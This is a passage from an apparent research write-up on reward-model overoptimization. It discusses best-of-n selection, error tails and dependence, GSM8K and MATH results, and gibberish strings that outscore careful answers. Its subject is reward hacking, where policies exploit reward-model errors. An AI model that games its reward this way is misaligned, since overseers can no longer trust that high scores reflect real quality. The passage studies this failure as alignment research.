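| Error is heavy-tailed and independent | Rises, then returns to the average of V | The mean score of best-of-n grows faster than log n |
| Error is light-tailed and independent, with outliers | Rises, falls, then rises again | Best-of-n recovers at very large n |

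Kwa and colleagues favor the view that error depends on true reward, and suggest that policies optimized for high error may activate features of the reward model that are undesirable by the true standard. Existing data can confirm dependence in at least some cases, because independent error, however heavy its tail, cannot push the mean true reward of best-of-n below that of the reference policy. If two outputs have the same error, the better one has a higher score and therefore at least as high a chance of selection. With independent error, selection can therefore only raise the mean true reward or leave it unchanged.

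In GSM8K experiments by Huang and colleagues, best-of-8192 with the OASST reward model performed worse than the reference policy. For Mistral-7B, the loss was about six times its standard error. On MATH, a harder test, the same pairing lost 20.1%, with a standard error of 8.3. The reward model's error must therefore depend on whether an answer is correct, at least on some problems. OASST and the smaller model that Kwa and colleagues measured are both OpenAssistant models based on Pythia 1.4B. If they are the same model, a reward model with nearly normal scores caused this overoptimization. The comparison is imperfect, because Kwa and colleagues measured scores for random tokens rather than answers to math problems.

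A wider spread among incorrect answers, a specific form of dependence, was common in the data of Yano and colleagues but often too small to matter at practical sample sizes. Some reward models show no such problem on particular tasks. Huang and colleagues plotted four reward models' scores for about 20,000 answers to a single GSM8K problem. ArmoRM separated correct and incorrect answers the most, and m(u) was 1 at the top of its range.

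If departure from the training data means only that a trained policy finds outputs π0 would never produce, it can't fully explain overoptimization. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, best-of-n also overoptimized, although it returns only samples from π0. But the gibberish attacks show how severe the problem can become under training. Their strings outscore careful answers, and their scores are too high for the curve m(u), estimated from reference outputs, to cover.

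The reward models in the original scaling experiments by Gao and colleagues could still have heavy tails. The best-of-n results do not settle this, because the gold reward had not returned to its starting level at the largest n tested. Kwa and colleagues add that better search might also reveal heavy tails in open reward models.

Measuring m(u) directly would separate most of these explanations. Scoring outputs takes little compute, and only those near the top need careful judgment. With 100,000 scored outputs for a prompt, judging the best 100 is enough to estimate the average true reward in the top 0.1%. Judging some outputs from a trained policy that received the same scores would then show whether training had added errors. The dataset that Yano and colleagues used already contains 10,000 answers per problem that can be checked automatically, so estimating m(u) for mathematics and programming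 needs no new human judgments.
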